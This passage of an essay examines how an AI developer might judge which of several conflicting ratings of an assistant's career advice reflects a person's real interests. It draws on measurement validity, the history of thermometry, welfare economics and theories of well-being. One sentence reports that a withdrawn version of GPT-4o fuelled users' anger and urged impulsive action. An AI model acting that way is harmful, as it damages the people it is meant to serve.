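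Independence is harder to check. If a criterion can be more accurate when A is better than when B is better, three criteria leave seven unknowns, and their answers supply only seven separate figures, too few to also test whether the errors are independent. A fourth criterion raises the count to fifteen figures and nine unknowns, which allows some checks. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) develops ways to detect groups of classifiers that share a hidden influence in addition to the truth. This could help a developer notice that two of five criteria make unusually similar mistakes, but it helps much less if all five share the influence. Dawid and Skene's model explains agreement by a single hidden variable, which they interpret as the truth, but a common error could play the same role in the formulas.

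If the developer misses a dependence, the method counts repeated evidence as new. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* warns that the resulting consensus will be overconfident.

### What the criteria have in common

Even if the criteria beat chance and pass every available test of independence, the factor that the method finds behind their agreement may not be the person's interests. It might be prudence, if failure statistics, worried friends and cautious experts all favour the safer answer. It might also be social approval, since people may give whichever rating sounds responsible when a researcher asks.

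An example with the same agreement scores as above shows how large the error might be. Suppose that the three criteria identify the more prudent answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and that the more prudent answer is better for the person only 60% of the time. The agreement scores are still 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the developer again estimates accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But the first criterion picks the better answer only 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and the second and third do so 56% and 54% of the time.

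Adding more criteria of the same kind would not help. If the developer combined 21 criteria that each identified the prudent answer 80% of the time, with independent errors, the majority would find the prudent answer almost every time. But the majority's answer would still be right about the person's interests only about 60% of the time, even though the criteria would seem to support it overwhelmingly.

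Having some trusted labels to check against does not fully solve this. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines studies that use language models to label online comments. Researchers typically compare a model's labels with a few hundred trusted ones and report how often they match. A high match rate on single comments does not certify a conclusion about how comments affect one another, such as whether toxic comments provoke toxic replies. That conclusion depends on how the model's errors in labeling a comment relate to its errors in labeling the reply, so researchers need trusted labels for both.

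A developer should be similarly careful about which questions a check includes. If career decisions make up 5% of the questions, a criterion could be wrong about every one of them and still score 90% overall. A high score on questions about recipes and televisions would be little evidence that the criterion can be trusted on questions about leaving a job.

### Different traits and different methods

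Psychologists have long worried that a questionnaire may measure something other than what its name suggests. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing for this by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

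Suppose people rate how much a piece of advice benefited them and how prudent it was, and a friend of each person rates the same two things. The correlations below are invented. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Benefit rated by the person, benefit rated by the friend | 0.50 |
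| Benefit rated by the person, prudence rated by the person | 0.70 |
| Benefit rated by the person, prudence rated by the friend | 0.48 |

Although the first figure looks encouraging by itself, the second is higher, so people may barely distinguish benefit from prudence or give high marks to everything. The third is almost as high as the first, so the friend's opinion about prudence predicts the person's rating of benefit nearly as well as the friend's opinion about benefit does. A developer should suspect that prudence explains most of the agreement.

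Much of the evidence for real measures is weaker than this test requires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues introduced in 1985, asks people how far they agree with five statements about their lives. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019) cites the scale's correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 with two older measures as evidence of convergent validity. But people fill in all three measures themselves, so a good mood or a habit of choosing high numbers could raise every score. When Diener and colleagues compared the scale with ratings from interviews with 53 elderly people in Illinois, they found a lower correlation of 0.43.

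Campbell and Fiske's test can expose a rival explanation only if somebody thinks to measure it. The test also relies on some idea of how closely the traits should be related. Prudent choices are often good for people, so a measure of benefit that had no relation to prudence would be suspicious too. How strong the relation should be depends partly on what benefit is.

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) make a broader criticism of how psychologists validate measures of well-being. Construct validation means checking that a questionnaire behaves as it should if it measures the intended quality. Alexandrova and Haybron think this is reasonable in principle, because researchers can balance a theory of the quality against people's answers and everything else they know. But they argue that in practice researchers rely on correlations and neglect the theory.

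Two welfare measures could both correlate with money, relationships, health and education but disagree about whether money or relationships matter more. Both patterns look plausible, so both measures could pass, even if only one is right.

People's evaluations of their lives tend to track income and other material conditions. Their reported feelings more closely track whether they have friends to rely on, learn new things and receive respect. Some researchers have preferred life evaluations because they respond more to the circumstances that interest governments. But if well-being consists in feeling good, it may depend less on those circumstances, and the correlations are equally consistent with that view.

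Statistical tests can also affect what a questionnaire includes. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule asks whether people feel attentive, alert and determined, but not whether they feel joyful, sad or anxious. Its designers started with a long list of English words for moods and shortened it using factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. They kept "attentive" because of how its ratings correlated with those of other words, although serenity and joy seem to matter far more to a good life.

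Alexandrova and Haybron therefore ask researchers to defend a measure's "normative validity", meaning that it reflects what is important about the quality being measured. They do not try to show how often existing measures fall short, and they accept that the mood scale may be a reasonable measure of well-being. But both of their main examples are among the field's most popular measures, and their criticism applies directly to triangulation. Correlations can rule out a measure that is unrelated to the others, but they may leave several that disagree about important cases.

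### What thermometers had

A defender of triangulation could reply that the same complaints would once have applied to temperature. Eighteenth-century scientists had no trustworthy thermometer to check the others against, yet thermometers eventually became very accurate. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang explains how in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces many of the original measurements.

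Scientists could not see temperature directly, so they inferred it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. They needed a rule linking the two, but to test the rule they seemed to need the true temperatures. They could set every thermometer to 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but the thermometers gave different readings in between. When mercury read 50°C, alcohol read 44 and water read 26.

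In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water. He assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should then mix to a temperature exactly halfway between, or 40 on a scale where water freezes at 0 and boils at 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected De Luc's assumption.

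In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that relied much less on theory. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, he reasoned, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

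His air thermometer contained a small mercury thermometer, which he used to correct for the air in the air thermometer's thin connecting tubes. He could use an instrument he had discredited because there was little air in the tubes and mercury's errors were small at those temperatures. One imperfect instrument can thus help to improve another, as part of a wider process that Chang calls "epistemic iteration". Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this process never reached a final proof, so scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

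Agreement was also useful at temperatures beyond the range of ordinary thermometers. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, says that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from Chang's book that we should devise several methods and believe the ones that agree.

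Agreement between methods is persuasive for kilns, because cooling and the expansion of air are such different processes that it is hard to think of an error they would share. Three ratings by the same person come from much more similar processes. A developer who wants to learn from thermometry should also check whether the conditions that helped Regnault apply to welfare.

His test assumed that an object has only one temperature in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value and says neither logic nor experience can prove it. The corresponding assumption about welfare is normative context-independence, which is much more open to doubt when a year in business may change what the person cares about.

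Regnault was also fortunate that his test gave a clear result. As the NYU notes point out, it would have failed if several types of thermometer had each been consistent but disagreed with one another. A developer could easily face this problem. If people reliably favour B after reading failure statistics and reliably favour A a year later, both criteria pass Regnault's test but still support different labels.

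Thermometry also had fixed points, though even the boiling point of water was not perfectly fixed, since water can sometimes get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. The NYU notes explain that steam gave a steadier temperature, and Henry Cavendish advised exposing the thermometer only to the steam. Welfare has some fixed points too. Two identical answers serve a person equally well, and it is better not to step in front of a bus. But thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agreed at 0 and 100 because their makers had set them to, and they differed by up to 24 degrees in between. Criteria can likewise agree about the bus and the evasive answer C while disagreeing about A and B.

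Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, accepts that circularity in measurement need not be harmful if theories and instruments can correct each other over time. But he points out that psychology lacks some of the means of correction. Other people cannot observe a person's satisfaction the way they can observe a column of mercury. It is also harder to establish regular laws that connect what people report with what they feel.

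Progress may still be possible. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi examines arguments that degrees of qualities such as happiness can be ranked but have no meaningful distances between them. If so, averaging three ratings would make no sense. He finds that these arguments fail, but says that optimists still have to propose exact theories and test them, which psychologists rarely do.

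He considers earthquakes a closer parallel to the human sciences than thermometers, because earthquakes are complicated and hard to experiment on. In 1935 Charles Richter defined an earthquake's magnitude by how strongly it shook a particular kind of seismometer, after correcting for distance. This definition could be tested, because instruments in different places should assign the same earthquake the same magnitude. Richter first limited his scale to Southern California, and later attempts to extend it revealed problems that led to better scales.

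A developer could try something similar with the business advice, where reading the failure statistics lowered the person's score from +2 to −1. The developer could predict that such statistics lower the score of any encouraging answer by three points, add three points to the informed ratings for other risky plans, and check whether the results match the immediate ratings. A match would be strong evidence of a stable pattern, but it would confirm only the size of the difference between the two conditions, not which one is biased.

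### Combining choices with feelings

Criteria can also serve different purposes instead of all being used to answer the same question. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) combine people's choices with their reports of how they feel, because each source has a problem that the other may solve.

Choices are an imperfect guide to welfare because making them can affect it. Suppose Norma has to divide some money with a friend. She would feel guilty about keeping it all, so she shares it equally, but she secretly wishes that someone else would give her everything. Letting her hand over the decision does not help, since she would feel responsible for that too. None of her choices can reveal what she would like others to do for her.

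Reported feelings pose a problem because someone has to combine them. Suppose Norman's comfort is 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness, where higher numbers are better. If he calls his overall happiness 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of tiredness. If he calls his satisfaction 5, he has given tiredness twice the weight of hunger. Bernheim and colleagues argue that the difference reflects what he associates with the words "happiness" and "satisfaction", which is no reason to prefer one set of weights.

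Their method has three steps:

1. Ask people how each option makes them feel, or would make them feel.
2. Use their choices to estimate how much weight they give to each feeling.
3. Ask how they feel when someone else makes the decision, and apply the same weights.

They tested it in an online experiment, with 2,365 participants in the main analysis. In a typical task, a participant could take $2 and give a partner $2, or take $4 and leave the partner with nothing. In other tasks, a computer chose the division. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, happiness, overall satisfaction and sense of fairness and unfairness.

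Happiness and satisfaction were the best predictors of what people chose, but guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction still helped to predict choices after the researchers controlled for those two. They conclude that happiness and satisfaction are not sufficient measures of welfare. Someone who thinks welfare is happiness could accept all the data and conclude instead that people do not always choose what is best for them.

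The researchers then converted the combined feelings into dollars. On average, the less equal division was worth $1.03 more to participants when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves, while the more equal division was worth $0.37 more. A planner who copied people's own choices would therefore overestimate how much they gain from having the more equal division imposed on them. When participants knew which alternative the computer had rejected, the gap for the more equal division fell to $0.17, which could be due to chance.

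Bernheim and colleagues estimated their model's weights from tasks in which participants could avoid the decision, and these weights accurately predicted choices in the simpler tasks. Asking about feelings before the choice instead of after made little difference. This is good evidence that the weights describe something stable, at least for sums of a few dollars.

The method uses feelings to describe the options and choices to set the weights, so its result is not evidence that the two independently point to the same answer. This approach assumes that what people ultimately want is to have certain mental states. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contentious, because it implies that things a person never becomes aware of cannot affect their welfare.

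The method could still help the developer interpret ratings of the business advice. In a separate survey by the same researchers, people said that unpleasant emotions made them avoid decisions about their careers. A low rating for answer A might therefore partly reflect the anxiety of deciding, and asking about that anxiety separately could show how much. But the developer would have to estimate each feeling's weight from a set of choices, and pride may get more weight if the person makes those choices when excited than after reading about failures. Someone who wants to build a real company, not just feel as if they had, would also object to a method that counts only feelings.

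### Evidence from the brain

People cannot easily adjust brain measurements to please a researcher, but *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) still sets four conditions for using them to judge welfare. Researchers must show that a signal measures what they claim, rule out other models of the decision that fit the data, state and defend their view of welfare, and consider how a policy would use the evidence.

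Smoking is the main example. On one theory, smokers weigh the pleasure against the harm and carry out a consistent plan. On another, cues such as the sight of a cigarette set off a desire that overrides their long-term goals. Both theories can predict the same purchases, the same response to higher prices and the same stated wish to quit. But they predict different patterns of "prediction error", the gap between the reward someone expected and the reward they got, which some brain cells appear to signal. Brain data could therefore help decide between the theories when choices cannot, although Zhu says that existing studies of young smokers do not meet the conditions for this.

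Even perfect brain data would not show what is good for the smoker. In Zhu's model, a person's choices and brain signals depend on how they learn and decide, and the welfare criterion appears only in the formula an evaluator uses to score the results. Replacing a criterion based on long-term goals with one based on immediate desires changes the score but not the probability of any observation, so no observation can be evidence for one criterion over the other.

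This conclusion follows partly from how Zhu sets up the model. Someone who believes that welfare is pleasure could say that welfare causes some of the brain signals, so measuring them would be a way of measuring welfare. But they would be relying on a theory of welfare that did not come from the scans.

Zhu's example of Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales by date of birth, shows how much the choice of criterion matters. The government's assessment judged the Act by health, and valued a year of life in good health at £70,000. Evidence about cravings could strengthen the claim that addiction distorts young people's choices, but it could not show that health was the right standard or how much the enjoyment of smoking should count. Similarly, Zhu says that developers need a separate argument before they can treat the reward signals inside AI systems trained on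 human feedback as measures of what is good for users.

### Weighting the criteria in the business case

The immediate and hindsight ratings favour answer A, and the informed rating favours B. A majority vote would choose A, but a developer with estimates of each criterion's accuracy can do better by weighting the criteria accordingly. If the errors are independent, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone rates them, the odds that A is better equal the odds that the immediate rating is right times the odds that the hindsight rating is right, divided by the odds that the informed rating is right. The table uses the accuracies from the earlier calculation.

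| Accuracy of the informed rating | Accuracies of the other two | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% and 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% and 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 80% and 70% | 51% |

The chance that A is better ranges from near certainty to almost even, depending on which criterion the developer trusts most. Whether the criteria err independently matters just as much. Suppose the informed rating is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 80% of the time but always err together because both reflect the same optimism. Those two then count as one criterion, and the chance that A is better falls to 31%.

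These figures also leave out the possibility that the criteria share the wrong target. If the criteria all track something that matches the person's interests only 60% of the time, the 94% in the first row falls to 59%.

The developer could try to estimate the accuracies from questions with clear answers, but a good record on those does not show how reliable a rating is when someone has to weigh independence against security. To measure that, the developer would need career decisions for which somebody already knew which advice had served each person better.

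## Whether a theory of interests can be avoided

Knowing which career advice served each person better requires some idea of what it means for advice to serve a person. Using information, hindsight or reflection to choose between conflicting ratings may require the same. If so, any criterion definite enough to rank conflicting judgements includes a view of what is good for people, and a developer who claims only to have corrected for bias has adopted that view without stating it.

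A view of people's interests may be a full theory or something much more limited. A substantive theory of interests is an account of what is good for people, not just of which procedure or condition of judgement to trust. Most belong to one of three families. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant and free of pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, or what they would want with better information. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as health, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

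Each family of theories has trouble with some cases. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Hedonism implies that a pleasant enough life in the machine would be ideal, which many people find hard to accept. A simple desire theory implies that someone who wants Uranus to change colour in the year 20,000 will have had a better life if it does. Objective lists can conflict with the alienation constraint, which *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* (Kelley 2021) describes as the idea that nothing can be good for a person who has no positive attitude towards it.

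### Kolmar's argument

Revealed-preference economists infer what people want from what they choose, and behavioural economists have extended the method to people whose choices are inconsistent. The method appeals partly because it seems to let economists measure welfare without taking a position on what people should value. Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that this neutrality is impossible because behaviour does not determine five things. The table applies these five to the business advice, on a natural reading of Kolmar's terms.

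| What behaviour leaves open | A question it raises about the business advice |
|---|---|
| How to divide up the alternatives | Is leaving the job in ignorance of the failure rate a different option from leaving it with that knowledge? |
| Which preferences count | Does a wish to create jobs in the town bear on the person's own welfare? |
| The rule that leads from preferences to choices | Did the person pick the answer they liked best, or the best one they noticed? |
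| The "social technology", or how people's choices combine to produce outcomes | Would the business have survived if the assistant had not encouraged so many competitors? |
| How preferences relate to experience | Would independence feel as good as the person's wish for it suggests? |

Kolmar adds a sixth problem, which makes the others worse. People often have no experience of a new option, so their preference for it rests on a description. The person in the business case has never run a business, so they cannot know at first hand what they are choosing.

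Some of these gaps have already come up. Norman's lunch order raised the question of how to divide up the alternatives, and Bernheim's family of three disagreed about the rule that leads from preferences to choices. Kolmar treats the gaps together and argues that economists can fill them only by deciding what people ought to care about. On his account, no version of the method is both definite enough to rank people's options and neutral about what is worth valuing. He concludes that revealed-preference economics is objectivist in practice, because economists present welfare as depending on people's own attitudes but rely on auxiliary assumptions that contain claims about what is good for people whatever their attitudes.

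### A full theory or a few value judgements

Kolmar's case against neutrality is convincing, but his conclusion about objectivism is more doubtful. Suppose an economist asks Norman whether he cares at what hour he orders his lunch, and uses his answer to divide up the options. The result depends on Norman's attitudes. Kolmar could reply that the economist still had to decide when to ask. That decision needs a defence, but relying on what Norman says when he isn't hungry only requires a claim about which of his attitudes count. It doesn't imply that any particular lunch is good for him regardless of what he wants.

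Whether such a claim makes a theory objectivist depends on how one distinguishes objectivist from subjectivist theories, which philosophers dispute. In Wall and Sobel (2025), *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall proposes that subjectivists are those who let attitudes that need no justification help determine what is good for a person. By that test, an economist who chooses when to ask Norman what he wants could still be a subjectivist if the economist then lets Norman's unexplained taste for soup determine what is good for him.

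Kolmar's argument also leaves open how much of a theory of interests a developer needs. Using the unanimity relation, P*, to rank answers A and B above the evasive answer, C, requires the assumption that at least one of the person's ratings matches their interests. This is a value judgement of a sort, but a mild one that hedonists and desire theorists could both accept. To rank A against B, the developer needs something stronger, such as a reason to give the informed rating more than 60% of the weight, but this is still only one judgement about one kind of decision.

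A developer who trains an assistant on millions of conversations will need many such judgements and some way of keeping them consistent. If the developer decides that independence outweighs security when people choose a job, the same question will come up when they choose a mortgage. The developer could answer case by case for a while, but the answers would gradually form something like a theory of interests.

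The philosopher Anna Alexandrova recommends "mid-level" theories of well-being. CRASSH's *Anna Alexandrova on measuring well being and alternatives to technocracy* describes these as theories about a particular kind of person in a particular context, such as a child or a patient near the end of life. They are less general but easier to use. For example, a palliative care doctor can look for signs of physical discomfort without having an opinion about the experience machine.

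Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, accepts that most policy decisions need nothing more general, but points out that a prime minister who divides a budget between health, education and defence has to compare their effects on people's lives overall. The developer has a smaller version of this problem. A mid-level theory of working life might list income, independence and security, but ranking A and B would require weighing these against one another, and against sleep and family life if the business affects those too.

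Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, want economists to state the values they rely on, but warn that defining welfare in advance, as a full theory does, may violate normative individualism, the principle that ties a person's welfare to their own choices. A hedonist might have to tell someone that B was better for them even though they chose A every time. This problem is a good reason to see whether something less than a full theory would be enough.

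### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson deny that satisfying a preference is what makes a life go well, but they think preferences can still be evidence of what does. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out Hausman's three conditions for relying on a person's choices:

1. The person has true beliefs about the available options.
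2. The person is a competent judge of what will benefit them.
3. The person is trying to benefit themselves.

Someone who is well informed, judges well and is self-interested will refuse a drink that contains arsenic. Someone who drinks it may not know what arsenic is, may be too distressed to judge well, or may be sacrificing themselves to prove that the water supply is poisoned. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman accepts that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare.

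To tell when people are competent judges, an economist needs some idea of what is good for them. Hausman admits this but thinks platitudes are enough, for example that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. We can accept these without knowing whether health is good in itself or only because it makes life more pleasant.

Hersch suggests a charitable reason why someone who has the platitudes might still consider people's choices. Economists can use the platitudes to find out in what kinds of situation people choose well, and then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. For example, there is no platitude about whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, but parents who choose other clothes sensibly can probably choose uniforms sensibly too.

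Hersch's main objection is that the same reasoning supports other measures just as strongly as it supports choices. It is also a platitude that people usually know how well their lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction are evidence of welfare too. Platitudes can expose some faulty measurements. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole, and everyone knows that a dime does not improve a life that much. But when two measures are both consistent with the platitudes and still disagree, the platitudes provide no way to choose between them.

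Such disagreements can be large. A colonoscopy study that Hersch cites found the same split between felt and remembered pain as the cold-water experiment. Patients' later preferences barely correlated with the procedure's length (0.03), but correlated fairly strongly with the average of the worst pain and the pain near the end (0.67). Governments may face a bigger conflict. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that income and happiness are much more weakly related across countries and over time than within a single country. Other economists dispute this, but if he was right, policies that increase national income may do little for reported happiness.

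The evidential view works well for the immediate rating of the business advice, since the person did not yet know how often businesses fail and so may not have met the first condition. The person comes closer to meeting it when giving the informed and hindsight ratings. But it is still uncertain whether the person judges more competently when frightened by the statistics or when proud of having tried, and we cannot settle this by appealing to platitudes.

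### Verdicts that the theories share

A developer could also rely on judgements that every major theory supports. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists nearly all agree that chronic pain is bad for people, though they explain why in different ways. They would probably also agree that an assistant serves people poorly if it fuels their anger and urges them to act impulsively, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did.

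Hersch objects that theories share verdicts only where nobody needed help, because any of them would have given the same result. This is a fair complaint against someone who promises to settle disputes between theories, but it matters less to a developer, who may be glad to have a label that holds on any of them. However, theories can agree about which things matter and still disagree about how much they matter. All three theories could count the anxiety of a year in business as bad and the pride as good, and still rank A and B differently.

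In a related approach, Wren-Lewis treats psychological well-being as something people need whatever else they want from life, much as they need basic liberties and an income. Severe depression, for example, makes it hard to pursue any goal. Hersch replies that this justifies promoting only one part of welfare. Wren-Lewis's argument would also give the developer a reason to avoid advice that risks causing depression, but no reason to choose one answer over another when both leave the person well enough to pursue their goals.

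Hersch himself proposes a compromise for public policy that combines what he regards as the core requirement of each family of theories. Hedonists and other mental-state theorists require that a benefit be part of the person's experience, desire theorists require that the person endorse it, and objective-list theorists require that it really happen. For policy purposes, welfare then consists of real experiences that people endorse. He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One likes ball games, another likes sports without physical contact, and the third likes team sports, so they settle on volleyball.

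The analogy also suggests a weakness in the compromise, since all three friends might find volleyball dull. Someone who unknowingly helps to cure a disease gains nothing from it on Hersch's account, although many desire and objective-list theorists would say that the person's life went better. Hersch is happy with that result and claims only that the compromise is useful, not that it is true. But the three requirements, although they exclude the experience machine, do not rank the year in business against the year in the job, because both could contain real experiences that the person endorses.

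### Deferring to people's own values

Hersch regards the pragmatic subjectivism of Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius as the most promising attempt to do without a theory. Haybron and Tiberius think that policymakers who want to improve people's lives should be able to justify their policies to those people. In practice, policymakers would rely on people's "personal welfare values", or what they value for their own lives. These values are more robust than preferences. For instance, someone who wants a cigarette now may consistently value health. Haybron and Tiberius leave open whether welfare depends on people's values, and accept that following those values will sometimes fail to benefit people.

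An assistant could take this approach by asking the person what matters to them before giving advice. That would often help, particularly if the person had never considered how much they value a steady income.

Hersch raises two problems. First, policymakers have to separate the values people hold for their own lives from those they hold for other reasons. For example, a parent who values a steady income may be thinking of the children, and it is unclear whether the parent or only the children would benefit. Second, and more importantly, Haybron and Tiberius need a reason to believe that people are seldom badly wrong about their own welfare. Nobody can check how often people are right about their welfare without knowing what welfare is. And if people's values are always right, welfare depends on those values after all, which is a substantive theory.

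Haybron and Tiberius have a good reply, but it would change the position they are defending. Much of their case rests on deference to citizens' values, and one can defer to a person's values out of respect without thinking those values are right. A developer could therefore train an assistant to follow people's stated values because how they live is up to them. This would be a reason to give people advice they would accept, but it would apply equally if the advice were bad for them, so it would not certify a label as a record of their interests.

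### A presumption that can be overturned

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a rule that regulators could adopt without agreeing on what welfare is. They should presume that people's choices about their own lives serve them well, if those people are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. If a car buyer turns down a $75 safety package with a rear-view camera, a regulator should first ask whether the buyer knew what the package would do and whether they were too optimistic about their driving.

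Unlike Bernheim, Sunstein would sometimes overrule people's ends as well as their means, because even an informed choice might lead to an early death and bring far too little in return, on any plausible account of welfare. He also thinks that few choices express only a judgement about ends. Norma, for example, probably prefers apples to pears because she expects to enjoy the taste more, and she could be wrong about that. If Sunstein is right, Bernheim's rule of deferring to people about their ends covers much less than his fruit examples suggest.

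Sunstein hopes that people can accept the presumption for different reasons, and it would be a sensible default for an AI assistant. But the presumption gives a clear result only if the person has made one informed choice, or several that agree. In the business case, the informed and hindsight ratings conflict, so a developer could presume in favour of either. Allowing the presumption to be overturned doesn't help, because that requires plausible accounts of welfare to agree, and here they may not.

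### Replacing welfare with opportunity

Sugden asks what people have the opportunity to choose, instead of trying to measure how well their preferences are satisfied. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, explains that one policy gives a person more opportunity than another, in Sugden's sense, if it includes every option the other does and adds something the person might conceivably want. The person's preferences don't have to be stable or consistent. Sugden thinks of people as identifying with all their actions, past, present and future. Someone who starts a business and later wishes they had not is therefore responsible for both attitudes, and nobody needs to decide which one expresses their true interests.

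Fumagalli objects that this method cannot compare two menus of options unless one contains the other. Three options can form 7 non-empty menus, and one menu contains the other in 12 of the 21 possible pairs. Ten options can form 1,023, and one contains the other in only about 11% of pairs. The share may be higher in practice because real policies do not produce menus at random, but many policies remove some options while adding others, and the method cannot compare the menus before and after such a change.

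Counting the options in each menu instead could mislead economists, because fifty nearly identical office jobs might offer less real choice than one office job and one farm job. Fumagalli argues that economists have to know something about people's preferences to decide which differences matter, but Sugden wants to define opportunity without them. Fumagalli concludes that opportunity is no better a foundation for welfare economics than preference, although he admits that preference-based approaches have serious problems too.

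An AI developer would face a more basic difficulty, because Sugden's criterion gives no reason to prefer answer A to answer B. The person can ignore either answer, so both leave them with the same options. The criterion might favour answer D, which suggests testing the business at weekends, if the person had not thought of doing so and we count only options that people know about. It also rests on a claim about interests, since Sugden holds that it is in everyone's interest to be able to satisfy whatever preferences they come to have. Many people would accept this modest claim, but someone who is exhausted by choices might not.

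None of these approaches ranks A against B without a further judgement about what is good for the person. *Theories of well-being and well-being policy* similarly concludes that policymakers often have to rely on a specific theory of well-being and should openly admit it.

### Whether adopting a theory ends the circle

Suppose the developer does adopt a theory, such as hedonism. The better answer is then the one that leads to a more pleasant life, and a rating that favours the other answer is mistaken. Measuring pleasure over several years would be very hard, but the developer would know what to measure and would not have to assume that any of the three ratings was correct.

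This doesn't work with every theory, because some define welfare by people's own judgements of it. On life-satisfaction theories, which are popular among social scientists, people are well off if they judge their lives to be going well. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that these theories are a type of desire theory, in which the desires concern one's life as a whole. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a view that Kelley calls judgement subjectivism: something is good for a person if and only if they would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for them.

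Such a view looks circular. Suppose that "fruit is good for Joe" means "Joe would believe that fruit is good for Joe". If we replace "fruit is good for Joe" inside that definition with its meaning, we get "Joe would believe that Joe would believe that fruit is good for Joe". The phrase we wanted to explain is still there, and further substitutions will not remove it. Philosophers still discuss the problem, as in *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (2025).

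The circle would also cause Joe a practical problem. If whatever he would settle on is good for him, he has no further fact about his welfare to consult while choosing between fruit and cake.

A defender could answer that the theory explains what makes fruit good for Joe, not what the word "good" means. Banknotes are money largely because people believe they are money, and this causes no confusion. But people who believe a note is money have something definite in mind: that shops will accept it. Joe would also need something in mind when he judges that fruit is good for him. If it is pleasure or health, his judgement seems to rest on one of the other theories. Ordinary desire theories avoid this problem, because Joe can want cake without any belief about his welfare.

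Dorsey's "proper conditions" are that the person has coherent beliefs about their own good and has fully considered what each option might be like. Someone who believes that being a philosopher is good for them only because they expect fame and fortune would fail the second condition. Full consideration raises much the same difficulties as full information. As for coherence, the person in the business case might meet that condition both after reading the statistics and a year later.

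Kelley's own objection concerns people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. He imagines Felicity, a philosopher who comes to believe this as a graduate student. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children, close friends and a successful career, and dies painlessly at 85. Mallory comes to the same belief in a similar way, but is later imprisoned and tortured every day until her captors kill her. Neither woman would judge that anything in her later life was good or bad for her, however carefully she considered it. Judgement subjectivism therefore implies that nothing in their later lives benefited Felicity or harmed Mallory, and that Felicity's later life was no better than Mallory's.

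Most people will find this absurd. A committed judgement subjectivist could object that Kelley assumes the theory is false when he says that torture harms Mallory. Kelley replies that if this begs the question, so does nearly every argument that tests a philosophical theory by its consequences. He is right, but his reply also shows that philosophers reject a theory of welfare when it conflicts with their judgements about cases. Those are themselves judgements about welfare that somebody makes under particular conditions. A developer who adopts a theory to correct people's judgements is therefore relying on other judgements to defend it.

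### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to reason in this situation, and in 1971 named its goal "reflective equilibrium". A person starts with judgements they hold firmly after thinking calmly about cases, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person revises whichever seems less secure. They also consider rival theories and relevant facts, and continue until everything fits together. They can revise any judgement along the way, and don't have to prove any of them before starting.

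Someone who finds hedonism attractive might begin with the judgement that torture harms Mallory, which hedonism explains easily. Their dislike of the experience machine is harder for hedonism to explain. They could give up hedonism, or decide that the dislike comes from a fear that the machine might break down. To choose, they could imagine a machine that never fails and see whether the dislike remains.

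This process is circular in a broad sense, but it can still provide the kind of reason certification requires. A developer who accepts a theory because of what it implies about torture, illness and friendship has not assumed which business advice is better. If the theory then favours B, its success in the other cases is a reason to trust a label that favours B. That reason would be much weaker if the developer had started with the business case and picked a theory to match.

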